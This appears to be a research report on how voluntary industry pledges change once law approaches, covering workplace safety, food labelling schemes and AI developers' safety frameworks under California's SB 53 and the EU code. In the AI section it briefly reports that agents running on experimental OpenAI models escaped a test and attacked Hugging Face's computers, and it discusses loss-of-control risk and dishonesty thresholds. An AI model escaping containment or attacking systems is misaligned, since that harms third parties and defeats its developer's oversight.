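Once inspectors can punish firms for violations, firms often complain that the rules are too vague. Harter describes employers in the 1970s who wanted assurance that a new machine guard would satisfy OSHA before they paid for it. The agency could not visit to advise them, because an inspector who saw a violation had to issue a citation. Harter's task force proposed a general duty to guard machines, with an optional appendix of designs that would satisfy that duty.

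Similarly, in online advertising, the Network Advertising Initiative's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the group's guidance as turning "broad legal requirements into operational practice". A company that must obey a broad privacy law has a reason to pay for more exact instructions, so the initiative now sells its members guidance that is more precise than its first code.

The grain companies wanted the opposite. OSHA proposed requiring them to clean up whenever dust was more than an eighth of an inch deep, and an official told Cheit that the agency needed a number to enforce the rule. The industry fought this limit about as hard as it fought a much stricter one, although Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the private committee, already used an eighth of an inch in its internal rules. Companies feared that even a well-run elevator would exceed the limit somewhere on a busy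 day, and they did not trust inspectors to be reasonable.

Firms may therefore want precise wording for things they can do once and prove, such as fitting a guard or posting a link, and resist it where thousands of small lapses could each count as a breach. If so, as a law approaches, some promises in a code should become more exact, while others move into vaguer language, an appendix or a guideline. A study that measured only a code's average vagueness could miss both changes.

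## Do pledges that become law favour incumbents? Food labelling

A precise rule can still suit the companies that drafted it, because they chose what it measures. Food labelling is a good place to look for this because manufacturers in Europe and the United States designed their own labels while governments were considering compulsory ones, and some of those labels later shaped the law.

A label can favour a large manufacturer over smaller rivals if it costs the rivals more per packet. It can also favour all manufacturers over their customers if it presents facts in a form that few shoppers will use. The table describes four schemes, including one that governments wrote.

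| Scheme | Who wrote it | Law in prospect at the time | What the law took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline daily amounts, Europe, mid-2000s | Manufacturers and some supermarkets | An EU labelling law, proposed in 2008 | Most of the daily amounts; front labels stayed voluntary |
| Facts Up Front, US, 2011 | Grocery manufacturers and retailers | A possible federal front-of-pack rule | Nothing so far |
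| Health Star Rating, Australia and New Zealand, 2014 | Governments, with industry, health and consumer groups | A compulsory version if too few companies used it | The whole label, if ministers approve |
| SmartLabel, US, 2015 | Grocery manufacturers and retailers | A Vermont law due in 2016, and federal bills to override it | A digital link as one way to comply |

### Percentages or colours

In March 2006 Britain's Food Standards Agency recommended a front-of-pack label with traffic-light colours. Red meant a high level of fat, saturated fat, sugar or salt, amber meant a medium level and green meant a low one. Kellogg, Nestlé, PepsiCo and other manufacturers, along with the supermarket chain Tesco, preferred a label based on guideline daily amounts. It showed each nutrient in a portion as a percentage of an adult's daily guideline, with no colour or comment. That year the manufacturers'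 European association recommended this label to companies across the EU.

The companies could see that a law was possible, since the European Commission was already reviewing the EU's labelling rules. In 2008 it proposed making manufacturers print the main nutrition figures on the front of the packet. The industry lobbied hard against compulsory colours, and the European Parliament voted them down in June 2010. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, put the industry's spending on the fight at €1 billion, though that figure is hard to check. The regulation the EU adopted in 2011 made a nutrition table compulsory from December 2016, usually on the back, and left front-of-pack labels voluntary.

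The compulsory nutrition table required little of most companies. FLABEL, an EU research project, had checked about 37,000 products in the EU and Turkey and found nutrition information on the back of roughly 85% of them.

Lawmakers also adopted most of the industry's daily amounts, including 70 grams of fat, 90 grams of sugars and 6 grams of salt, and renamed them reference intakes. The sugar figure makes soft drinks look less sugary. A can of cola with 35 grams of sugar supplies 39% of the 90 grams. The World Health Organization advises people to get less than 10% of their energy from free sugars, meaning added sugars and those in honey, syrups and juice. That is about 50 grams in a diet of 2,000 kilocalories, and the can supplies 70% of it. The industry's figure is higher because it also covers the sugar in whole fruit and milk, which cola doesn't contain.

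Companies could also choose the portion size, which is one sign of a tilted pledge. The label on a breakfast cereal that is a quarter sugar shows 8% of the daily amount of sugar for a 30-gram portion, but someone who pours 60 grams gets 17%. British traffic-light labels use amounts per 100 grams for most foods, so this cereal gets a red mark for sugar however small a portion the company picks.

Mexico went further than the EU in 2014 by making a daily-amount label compulsory on the front of packets. The label measured sugar against 360 kilocalories a day, which is the same 90 grams. Manufacturers had promoted this format, but in October 2020 black octagons with warnings such as "excess sugars" began to replace it, so a law that companies like may later be changed in ways they don't.

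European manufacturers didn't keep colour-coded labels off the shelves either. Britain launched a voluntary label in 2013 that combined colours with percentages, and in 2017 France adopted Nutri-Score, which grades each food from A (green) to E (red). But manufacturers kept the right to leave both labels off their products.

### How well shoppers understand the labels

In one experiment, the percentage labels that the industry preferred helped people identify healthier foods, but less than traffic-light colours did. Borgmeier and Westenhoefer (2009), in *Impact of different food label formats on healthiness evaluation and food choice of consumers*, showed 420 German adults 28 pairs of foods and asked which food in each pair was healthier. People who saw no label got 20.2 pairs right on average, people who saw traffic lights got 24.8, and people who saw percentage labels scored in between.

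A much larger experiment found the same weakness. Egnell, Talati, Hercberg and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, asked about 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank pizzas, cakes and breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five. Nutri-Score improved the rankings most, followed by traffic lights, the Health Star Rating, a warning symbol and, last, the industry's percentages. Some of the researchers had helped develop Nutri-Score, which is a reason to be more cautious about its top result than about the poor result for the percentages.

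The percentages may be less of a problem than what companies left out. A 2009 study for the Food Standards Agency found that comprehension of different British labels ranged from 58% to 71%. The label people understood best combined percentages with colours and the words "high", "medium" and "low".

Better understanding doesn't always change what people buy. In the German experiment, the label didn't affect which foods people chose for themselves. Dubois, Albuquerque, Allais and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, reported a trial in 60 French supermarkets that included Nutri-Score, traffic lights and an updated version of the industry's percentages. Effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score, the most effective label, raised purchases of the healthiest third of products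 by 14% but didn't reduce purchases of the least healthy. It improved the nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought by only about 2.5%. In New Zealand, a trial with 1,357 shoppers found that neither traffic lights nor health stars made purchases significantly healthier than the ordinary nutrition table.

The industry's choice therefore probably reduced shoppers' understanding somewhat, and the quality of their diets much less. But these trials kept the products the same, so they can't show how many companies would have changed their recipes to avoid a red mark if the EU had made colours compulsory. Such changes, like taking sugar out of a cereal, could matter more than any change in what shoppers pick.

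### A code instead of words on the packet

SmartLabel looks more like an attempt to write a law in advance. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food from July 2016. The Grocery Manufacturers Association sued the state and lobbied Congress to override the law. In December 2015 it launched SmartLabel with the supermarkets' association. Shoppers use a phone to scan a square code on the packet, which opens a web page that lists ingredients, allergens and nutrients and can also disclose genetic engineering.

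The association had good reason to think lawmakers might accept such a code. Early in 2015 the secretary of agriculture, Tom Vilsack, had suggested to Congress that a scannable code could settle the argument over labels. This is better evidence that the industry anticipated a law than we have in most of the earlier cases, because the official who would run a federal scheme had described the idea before the industry launched its version.

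Congress passed a federal labelling law in July 2016, within weeks of Vermont's taking effect. Judge Collins (2025) sets out the federal law's terms in *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins*, a federal appeals court opinion. Manufacturers must disclose "bioengineered" food by text, symbol or digital link, whichever they choose. States can't have disclosure rules that differ from the federal ones. Manufacturers that use a digital link must print "Scan here for more food information" next to it, a phrase that doesn't tell shoppers what the information is about.

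The industry didn't get everything it wanted. It had backed a bill that would have overridden state laws and kept disclosure voluntary. The House of Representatives passed that bill in 2015, but a similar one failed in the Senate, and the digital link became part of a compromise. Congress also told the Department of Agriculture to study whether shoppers could use the links and, if they couldn't, to offer a comparable alternative.

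The consultancy Deloitte did the study for the department in 2017 and found that 85% of participants ran into technical problems. The department concluded that digital links would not give shoppers enough access to the disclosure during ordinary shopping. Collins recounts that the department then added a text-message option but kept the links, because it believed the law gave it no power to remove them. Grocery retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020. A district court found both options unlawful but left them in force, and in October 2025 the appeals court ruled that the district court should have struck them down.

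In August 2026 the district court set 1 January 2028 as the end date for both options and refused the government's request to wait until 2029 (Begley and Schultz 2026, *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*). The disclosure rule became fully compulsory in January 2022, so manufacturers will have had six years in which they could use a code instead of words or a symbol. They may get a revised version of the code option, since the department plans to propose new rules on digital links in spring 2027.

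The same order ends an exclusion for foods so refined that tests can't detect modified genetic material. Products such as chips and sodas made with refined corn oil or sugar may now need a disclosure (Zimmerman, 2026, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*). But the appeals court let the department keep requiring the word "bioengineered", which the retailers and consumer groups had called less familiar than "GMO". Manufacturers may add "GMO" but don't have to.

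The digital link made it harder for shoppers to find out whether food was genetically engineered, which many of them wanted to know. This mainly limited their choice and probably did little harm to their health, since a 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that genetically engineered crops were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

### Facts Up Front and the proposed American label

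The associations behind SmartLabel had already written a voluntary nutrition label. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would look into front-of-pack labels, and it helped sponsor a study by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health. In January 2011, between the study's two reports, the associations announced the label that became Facts Up Front, with a publicity campaign of at least $50 million. That October the institute instead recommended a simple symbol that would rate each food with points.

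The FDA didn't propose a compulsory label until January 2025. Its *Food Labeling* (2025) would require a small box on most foods that carry the federal nutrition panel. Hogan Lovells' *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling* (2025) describes the design, and the table compares it with the industry's original one.

| | Facts Up Front, 2011 | Proposed federal label, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
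| Calories | Yes | No |
| Saturated fat and sodium | Amount and percentage of the recommended daily value | Percentage, marked "High", "Med" or "Low" |
| Sugar | Grams of all sugars, with no percentage | Percentage for added sugars, marked "High", "Med" or "Low" |
| Vitamins, fibre and similar nutrients | Up to two, if the company wishes | None |

Facts Up Front let the maker of a sugary cereal advertise its added vitamins alongside its sugar, without telling shoppers that the sugar was high. The FDA's box would tell them the sugar was high and leave out the vitamins. Like the industry's label, the box would show percentages and use no colours. The FDA (2025) chose this design because, in its experiment with nearly 10,000 adults, the black-and-white version with percentages did best at helping people identify healthier foods. The industry's format was therefore a reasonable starting point,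 but it lacked the words "Low", "Med" and "High", which make the figures easier to interpret.

Fourteen years passed between the industry's label, Facts Up Front, and the FDA's proposed rule. The label may have contributed to the delay, but the FDA also spent part of that time, until 2016, redesigning the panel on the back of the packet. Food trade associations opposed the FDA's plan for the front label, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Proposes Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling on Foods* (2025).

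The proposal is still not law. The Daily Intake (2025) counted more than 13,000 comments and reported that the government planned to publish the final rule in May 2026. In January 2026 the agency said it would prepare options for that rule. Covington's *FDA Releases Its Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables and Guidance Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency saw wide support for a front label but disagreement about the design. No final rule came out in May, though Morrison Foerster's *Summer So Far* (2026) notes that the government's July agenda still listed one.

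The design may also change. In June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he wanted to overhaul front-of-pack labels once the government had defined ultra-processed food. *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition* (Crawford, 2026) reports that he might choose a traffic-light style. The government published a draft definition on 2 December, but *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods* (Zimmerman, 2026) gives no date for any label that might follow. *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (Mayne, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Kennedy about labels, he said a proposed rule was already out. Mayne, a former FDA official, knows of no reason the agency had to wait for the definition before finishing that rule.

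If the government chooses colours, Facts Up Front will have given the industry more time but had no effect on the law. For now, companies can use it or print no nutrition label on the front.

### Stars on the better products

In Australia, governments adopted their own label instead of the industry's. The Australian Food and Grocery Council had promoted a daily-amount label since 2006. An official review recommended traffic-light labels in 2011, but ministers rejected them. Federal, state and New Zealand officials then worked with industry, health and consumer groups on the Health Star Rating, which scores a packaged food from half a star to five stars. Ministers warned in 2013 that they would require the label if voluntary use failed, and companies could start using it in 2014.

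*Uptake of Australia's Health Star Rating System* (Jones, Shahid and Neal, 2018) found that 28% of eligible Australian products displayed the stars in 2017. About three-quarters of those products had scored three stars or more. A company could put the stars on its five-star muesli and leave them off its one-star biscuits, so shoppers often had no rating for the least healthy foods.

In theory, shoppers could work this out. Suppose that five cereals deserve one, two, three, four and five stars, and that shoppers assume any cereal without a label is average. The makers of the four-star and five-star cereals then gain by labelling them. Once they do, shoppers should expect the remaining cereals to average two stars, so the maker of the three-star cereal gains by labelling it too. The same reasoning then applies to the two-star cereal. Only the worst cereal would be left without a label, and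 shoppers would know it was the worst. The actual uptake suggests that few shoppers reason this way, or that few mind a low rating.

Ministers later set targets for the stars to appear on 50% of eligible products by November 2023 and 70% by November 2025. In late 2023 the stars were on only about a third of products in each country. Companies had a clear target to meet if they wanted to prevent a law, but as a group they missed it. Each company may have hoped that others would raise the average, or may have stopped believing a ten-year-old threat.

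The threat is now more concrete. Food Processing's *Mandatory Health Star Rating revised for a second consultation* reports that the two countries' joint food regulator has drafted a rule that would require the stars on most packaged foods and fix their design, position and method of calculation. Comments close on 23 December 2026, and the label remains voluntary in the meantime. Companies would have three years to comply, with a separate two-year period for stock already in trade. Even if ministers approved the rule in 2027, some packets might not carry stars until after 2030. Ministers discussed the stars again on 4 December, and Food Processing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in December* (2026) mentions plans for an advertising campaign from February to May 2027 but no final decision.

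A compulsory rule would remove the choice that has suited manufacturers best. It would adopt the governments' label in full, including its scoring method, and give companies with low-scoring products none of what they had asked for.

### The effect on small rivals

None of these schemes seems designed to hurt small manufacturers. Compulsory labels could easily do so, because redesigning a packet is a fixed cost, like the safety test in the earlier example. A large company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs could have asked for compulsory labels on everything, but the large manufacturers spent heavily to keep front-of-pack labels voluntary, which spared small firms the expense too.

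Lawmakers also protected small firms. The EU's 2011 regulation exempts food that a producer supplies in small quantities directly to consumers or to local shops. Collins notes that the American law on bioengineered food exempts very small manufacturers and gives other small ones more ways to disclose. The FDA explained that, under the proposed American nutrition label, companies with less than $10 million in annual food sales would have four years to comply, a year longer than the rest.

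National manufacturers gained more than local ones when Congress overrode Vermont's law. A company that sold in every state would have had to print separate packets for Vermont or change its labels everywhere, while a bakery that sold only in Vermont needed one label either way. The federal law spared the national company that cost but put no new burden on the bakery, which was probably exempt if it was small enough.

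Sugar-beet growers gained the clearest advantage over a competitor. Nearly all American sugar beets are genetically engineered and American sugar cane is not, but refining leaves the two sugars almost identical. By 2015 the chocolate maker Hershey was replacing beet sugar with cane sugar in some of its best-known products because some customers wanted to avoid genetic engineering. The department's exclusion for highly refined foods meant that beet sugar usually needed no disclosure, so manufacturers had one less reason to switch. Two sugar-beet industry associations joined the lawsuit to defend the rules and protect their industry against cane growers. The exclusion they defended came from the department's 2018 rule and had not been part of the SmartLabel pledge.

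## What AI developers did as their safety commitments gained legal force

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework on 19 September 2023. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers kept publishing revised frameworks while legislation was being developed, so we can compare their promises before and after the laws.

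### From the White House to the states

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House. These included testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and publishing reports on what their models could and couldn't do. The commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market.

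Sixteen companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a framework defining when a risk became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts 12 companies that have adopted frameworks.

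California's legislature first tried to regulate these companies in 2024 with SB 1047. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 dropped those provisions and relied mainly on disclosure and the companies' own frameworks.

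| | Date | What developers promise or must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Test models, protect weights, report on abilities | None of their own |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish a framework; don't build or deploy a model with intolerable risks | None of their own |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Fines for breaking the AI Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
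| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's legislature had passed a much tougher bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law is close to California's.

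### How California's law works

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must have a framework only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

According to the text in AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could presumably comply by describing when it does.

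The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. The framework therefore determines much of what the report must contain. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of models.

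A developer can weaken its framework without advance notice or anyone's approval, as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's AI Act could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, and California would need to prove 600 separate violations to fine it that much.

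The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The position in December 2026

SB 53 remains in force, but it does not apply where federal law overrides it. In his signing message, quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Newsom encouraged the legislature to align the state's rules with any federal standards Congress adopts, while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53".

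In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override the states since then. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would have displaced state AI laws for three years. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

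Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

### Whether developers foresaw the law

The White House commitments showed unusually plainly that the companies expected a law. The companies stated that they intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. At least one company also thought the pledges might influence the law. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, said at the time that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and that the commitments contributed specific practices to that discussion.

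Anthropic was more explicit. Six weeks after it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a British government summit that such policies were "a prototype for" regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped governments would turn the best elements of several companies' policies into testing and auditing rules, rather than copy Anthropic's policy word for word. Anthropic still describes the kind of risk governance it wants as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

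Amodei made his statement almost immediately after the first version of Anthropic's policy, whereas the chemical association and the Australian banks made comparable ones while lobbying over a law or revising an existing code. He was speaking to governments, and a company would naturally present its policy to them as a contribution, but Anthropic's later support for legislation makes it hard to dismiss the remark as flattery. He had in mind rules that governments would write after studying several policies, but California let each company decide what its policy would say and required the company to follow it.

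In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. This counts against the view that firms hold back in their pledges for fear of setting a high legal minimum, and fits the view that they write pledges as a first draft of the law they want. But Anthropic may also have been writing for its staff, many of whom had joined because they worried about AI risks. It could also revise the policy at any time, so a bold first version was less risky than it would have been for a firm that couldn't change its pledge.

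The other companies gave weaker signs of expecting their pledges to become law. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. The timing suggests that they were responding to the summits. Governments had asked for the pledges, but a company could meet that request without expecting lawmakers to use its text.

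### Which laws they supported

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it. After lawmakers amended the bill at Anthropic's request, the company concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

AI developers also disagreed about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that it would formalise what leading developers already did and that, without such a law, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or agreed to testing with a federal agency. The California State Assembly recorded opposition from two technology trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while the state's chamber of commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

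OpenAI later changed its position. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 nationally. In July, agents running on its experimental models escaped from a test and attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

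The chemical association also came to support a national law after several states had acted and its members had already paid to comply. OpenAI had similar reasons to ask for a stricter law. Fortune (2026) reports that tightening security for testing and training had taken "substantial engineering work", and a company that has paid for this loses little if the law makes its rivals pay as well. But California's attorney general was also investigating OpenAI that autumn, and asking for a stricter law is one way to repair a reputation. The request is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to hurt competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold also spares most newcomers, so a stricter version would mainly burden OpenAI's largest rivals.

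*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the process as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". That seems right for the period after 2024, when each new company framework drew on laws that had drawn on earlier frameworks.

### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice is a cleaner test than SB 53 because companies could refuse to sign it. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

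| Company | Response in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed the whole code |
| Google | Signed the whole code, while warning that it might slow AI development in Europe |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter, and called the copyright rules overreach |
| Meta | Refused to sign |

Meta refused to sign the code, although it had accepted similar ideas in Seoul fourteen months earlier. It promised then to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to much the same, in more detail. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Copyright concerns can't fully explain the refusal, because Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Meta seems to have been willing to make this kind of promise to governments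 but not to a regulator.

Politics may also have been a reason, since the Trump administration had been attacking European technology rules. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in the same political climate. If legal force generally discouraged AI companies from making safety promises, more of them would probably have refused.

They may have signed partly because the code adds little to what the Act would require of them anyway. The platforms that signed the EU's hate-speech code were in a similar position.

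### One document for the law and another for everything else

The most visible response was to write a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic says much of it came from practices the company had followed for years.

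OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the longer document that the EU code requires. OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". It also keeps its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the announcement calls the foundation of its approach, including for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026).

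The new framework is worded more cautiously. OpenAI describes risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but promises to use them to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and defines none for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. Much of the text describes in the present tense what OpenAI does, which is easier to revise than a promise about what it will do.

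The framework also has a narrower scope. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally. Its definition of severe harm uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework can use a different definition and doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model.

Australia's banks similarly kept specific promises in an enforceable code and left aspirational ones in guidelines. This split fits the prediction that firms avoid exposing their most ambitious promises to penalties. The AI companies also had a practical reason for it, since California and the EU define risks and covered models differently, and a document that satisfies both would be a clumsy guide for the engineers who have to use it. Either way, SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies to the document with the less ambitious promises.

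The law may still apply to the larger developers, because its ban on misleading statements isn't limited to the compliance document. A company that announced a voluntary policy and then secretly ignored it might break the law even if its compliance document was accurate.

### Promises to pause

The largest retreat was from the promise to pause training. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't make a more capable model safe. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would consult governments before invoking the exception.

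Anthropic loosened this commitment in stages. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since its contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025 it narrowed its stricter security level to exclude some attacks by insiders, eight days before it first applied that level to a model.

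Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards moved into the second group. The policy includes a chapter of industry-wide recommendations and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, the company promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of them, and a public roadmap of safety goals. Version 3.4, reached by July, kept the same main headings.

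OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required staff to halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the danger had changed and publicly announced what it was doing.

That promise was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. OpenAI released Astra in September. A partial pause of a few weeks is less than "halt further development" suggests, but the policy seems to have had some effect on a valuable product. The legal framework's section on safeguards, by contrast,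 only bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risks are too high, and contains no explicit promise to stop training.

Legal force does not explain Anthropic's retreat well, even though version 3.0 appeared less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company had already moved its legal duties into another document, so it had little reason to weaken this one because of SB 53. The clauses about rivals also predate the law. Anthropic added its first in the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when American regulation looked less likely than it had for some time, and OpenAI added its own five months before SB 53 became law. The EU was drafting its code in those months, which could have made both companies more careful, but neither cited this as a reason.

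Competition explains the changes better. A pause by one company does little for safety if its rivals carry on, and that company loses customers and staff. The same free-rider problem made TikTok's fact-checking promises depend on what other platforms did. Promising to pause required little sacrifice when dangerous capabilities still seemed distant, but fast progress made the sacrifice much larger. Anthropic also cited Washington's lack of interest in safety rules and the difficulty of meeting its strictest security requirements without help from governments. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* notes that the company's capability thresholds had also proved "far more ambiguous" in practice than it expected.

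Of the four views, the view that pledges serve audiences other than lawmakers best explains this episode. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, and it dropped its most demanding promise when too few of them did. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

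### Where the law added promises

Developers extended some promises to cover certain risks because lawmakers had chosen them. The EU code names four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. In its 2026 legal framework, OpenAI restored a similar risk under the EU's name, harmful manipulation, but promised little more than to keep researching it. Anthropic's compliance framework, written for California, doesn't list manipulation among the risks it covers, and California's law doesn't require it to.

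Google DeepMind's framework moved in the same direction. Its early versions were tentative, and in the February 2025 version DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The September 2025 version, published two months after the EU code, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models, a subject covered by SB 53, which California's legislature had voted on nine days earlier. DeepMind had been studying both subjects for years, so the laws may have determined only when it acted.

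Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold and not to release one that reached "high". Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to deal with models that evade human control, a risk Meta's framework left out.

These additions fit the worked example of the ratchet effect, in which a firm has no reason to hold back once lawmakers have set the level themselves. But most of them only add subjects to a list, and a company can list a subject without promising much about it.

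xAI's framework shows how little a precise promise can require. The company finished it in August 2025, three weeks after signing the EU's safety chapter, which asks signatories to define in advance what level of risk they will accept. xAI supplied numbers. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Here the approach of binding law seems to have produced the narrow, exact and undemanding wording that the holding-back view predicts, though xAI may simply have set limits that its models could already meet.

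### Whether companies kept their pledges

Before any of these laws took effect, the companies' record was uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. These scores may understate how well companies kept their promises, since a company that protects its weights well without disclosing how would also score low.

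Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few companies had said how much risk they would accept or exactly what would make them pause. These scores reflect how much the companies promised, while Wang and colleagues measured whether companies kept their promises.

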